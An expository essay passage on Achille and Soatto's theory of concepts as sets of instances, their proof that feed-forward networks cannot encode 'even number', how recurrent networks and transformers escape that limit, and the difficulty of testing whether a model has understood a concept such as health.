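In *On Binding Objects to Symbols* (2022), Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto ask whether a network can contain an abstract concept at all. They identify a concept by the set of all its possible instances, which is usually infinite. For the concept of an even number, this is the set of all even numbers. A program encodes the concept if it correctly decides whether each case belongs to the set, or if it eventually lists every case that does.

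Being able to produce examples of a concept doesn't guarantee being able to recognise them, even in principle. A program can list all the programs that eventually stop, by running more and more of them for longer and longer and printing each one that finishes. But Turing proved that no program can always tell which programs stop and which don't.

Achille and Soatto prove that a feed-forward network, in which signals pass through each layer only once, can't encode "even number". They assume the network receives the number as a single quantity and uses only the usual mathematical operations. Such a network can divide the number line into only finitely many intervals, with one answer for each. It therefore gives the same answer for every number beyond the last boundary, even though odd and even numbers keep alternating. More connections or more training data would only move that boundary further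 out.

A network that can repeat a step has no such limit. It can count down from the number to zero, flipping a switch at each step, and the switch's final position shows whether the number was even. A network that reads the number digit by digit only needs to check the last digit. Language models process text in tokens and feed each output back in as input, so they can repeat steps too. According to Achille and Soatto, transformers can in principle encode any computable concept, but current training methods may fail to find the right connections.

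The theorem is weaker evidence against machine understanding than it sounds. A feed-forward network can be right about every number up to some very large limit, and people also make mistakes with numbers that are too long. The definition also fits health badly, because it requires every case to either belong or not belong. If nothing settles whether a man with slightly raised blood pressure is healthy, there is no sharply defined set for a network to encode.

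Achille and Soatto say that a learner understands a concept if, after finitely many observations, it settles on a correct program and never changes it. An outside observer can't tell from the learner's answers when this has happened. A machine that has produced a million correct digits of π may get the next one wrong, so they recommend continuous testing. They add that outsiders usually can't read the program. Nanda and colleagues did read the program in the modular-addition network, and learned more about how it adds than they could have from its answers alone. An examiner looking for the concept of health in a large model, where many mechanisms operate at once, still has to rely mainly on tests.
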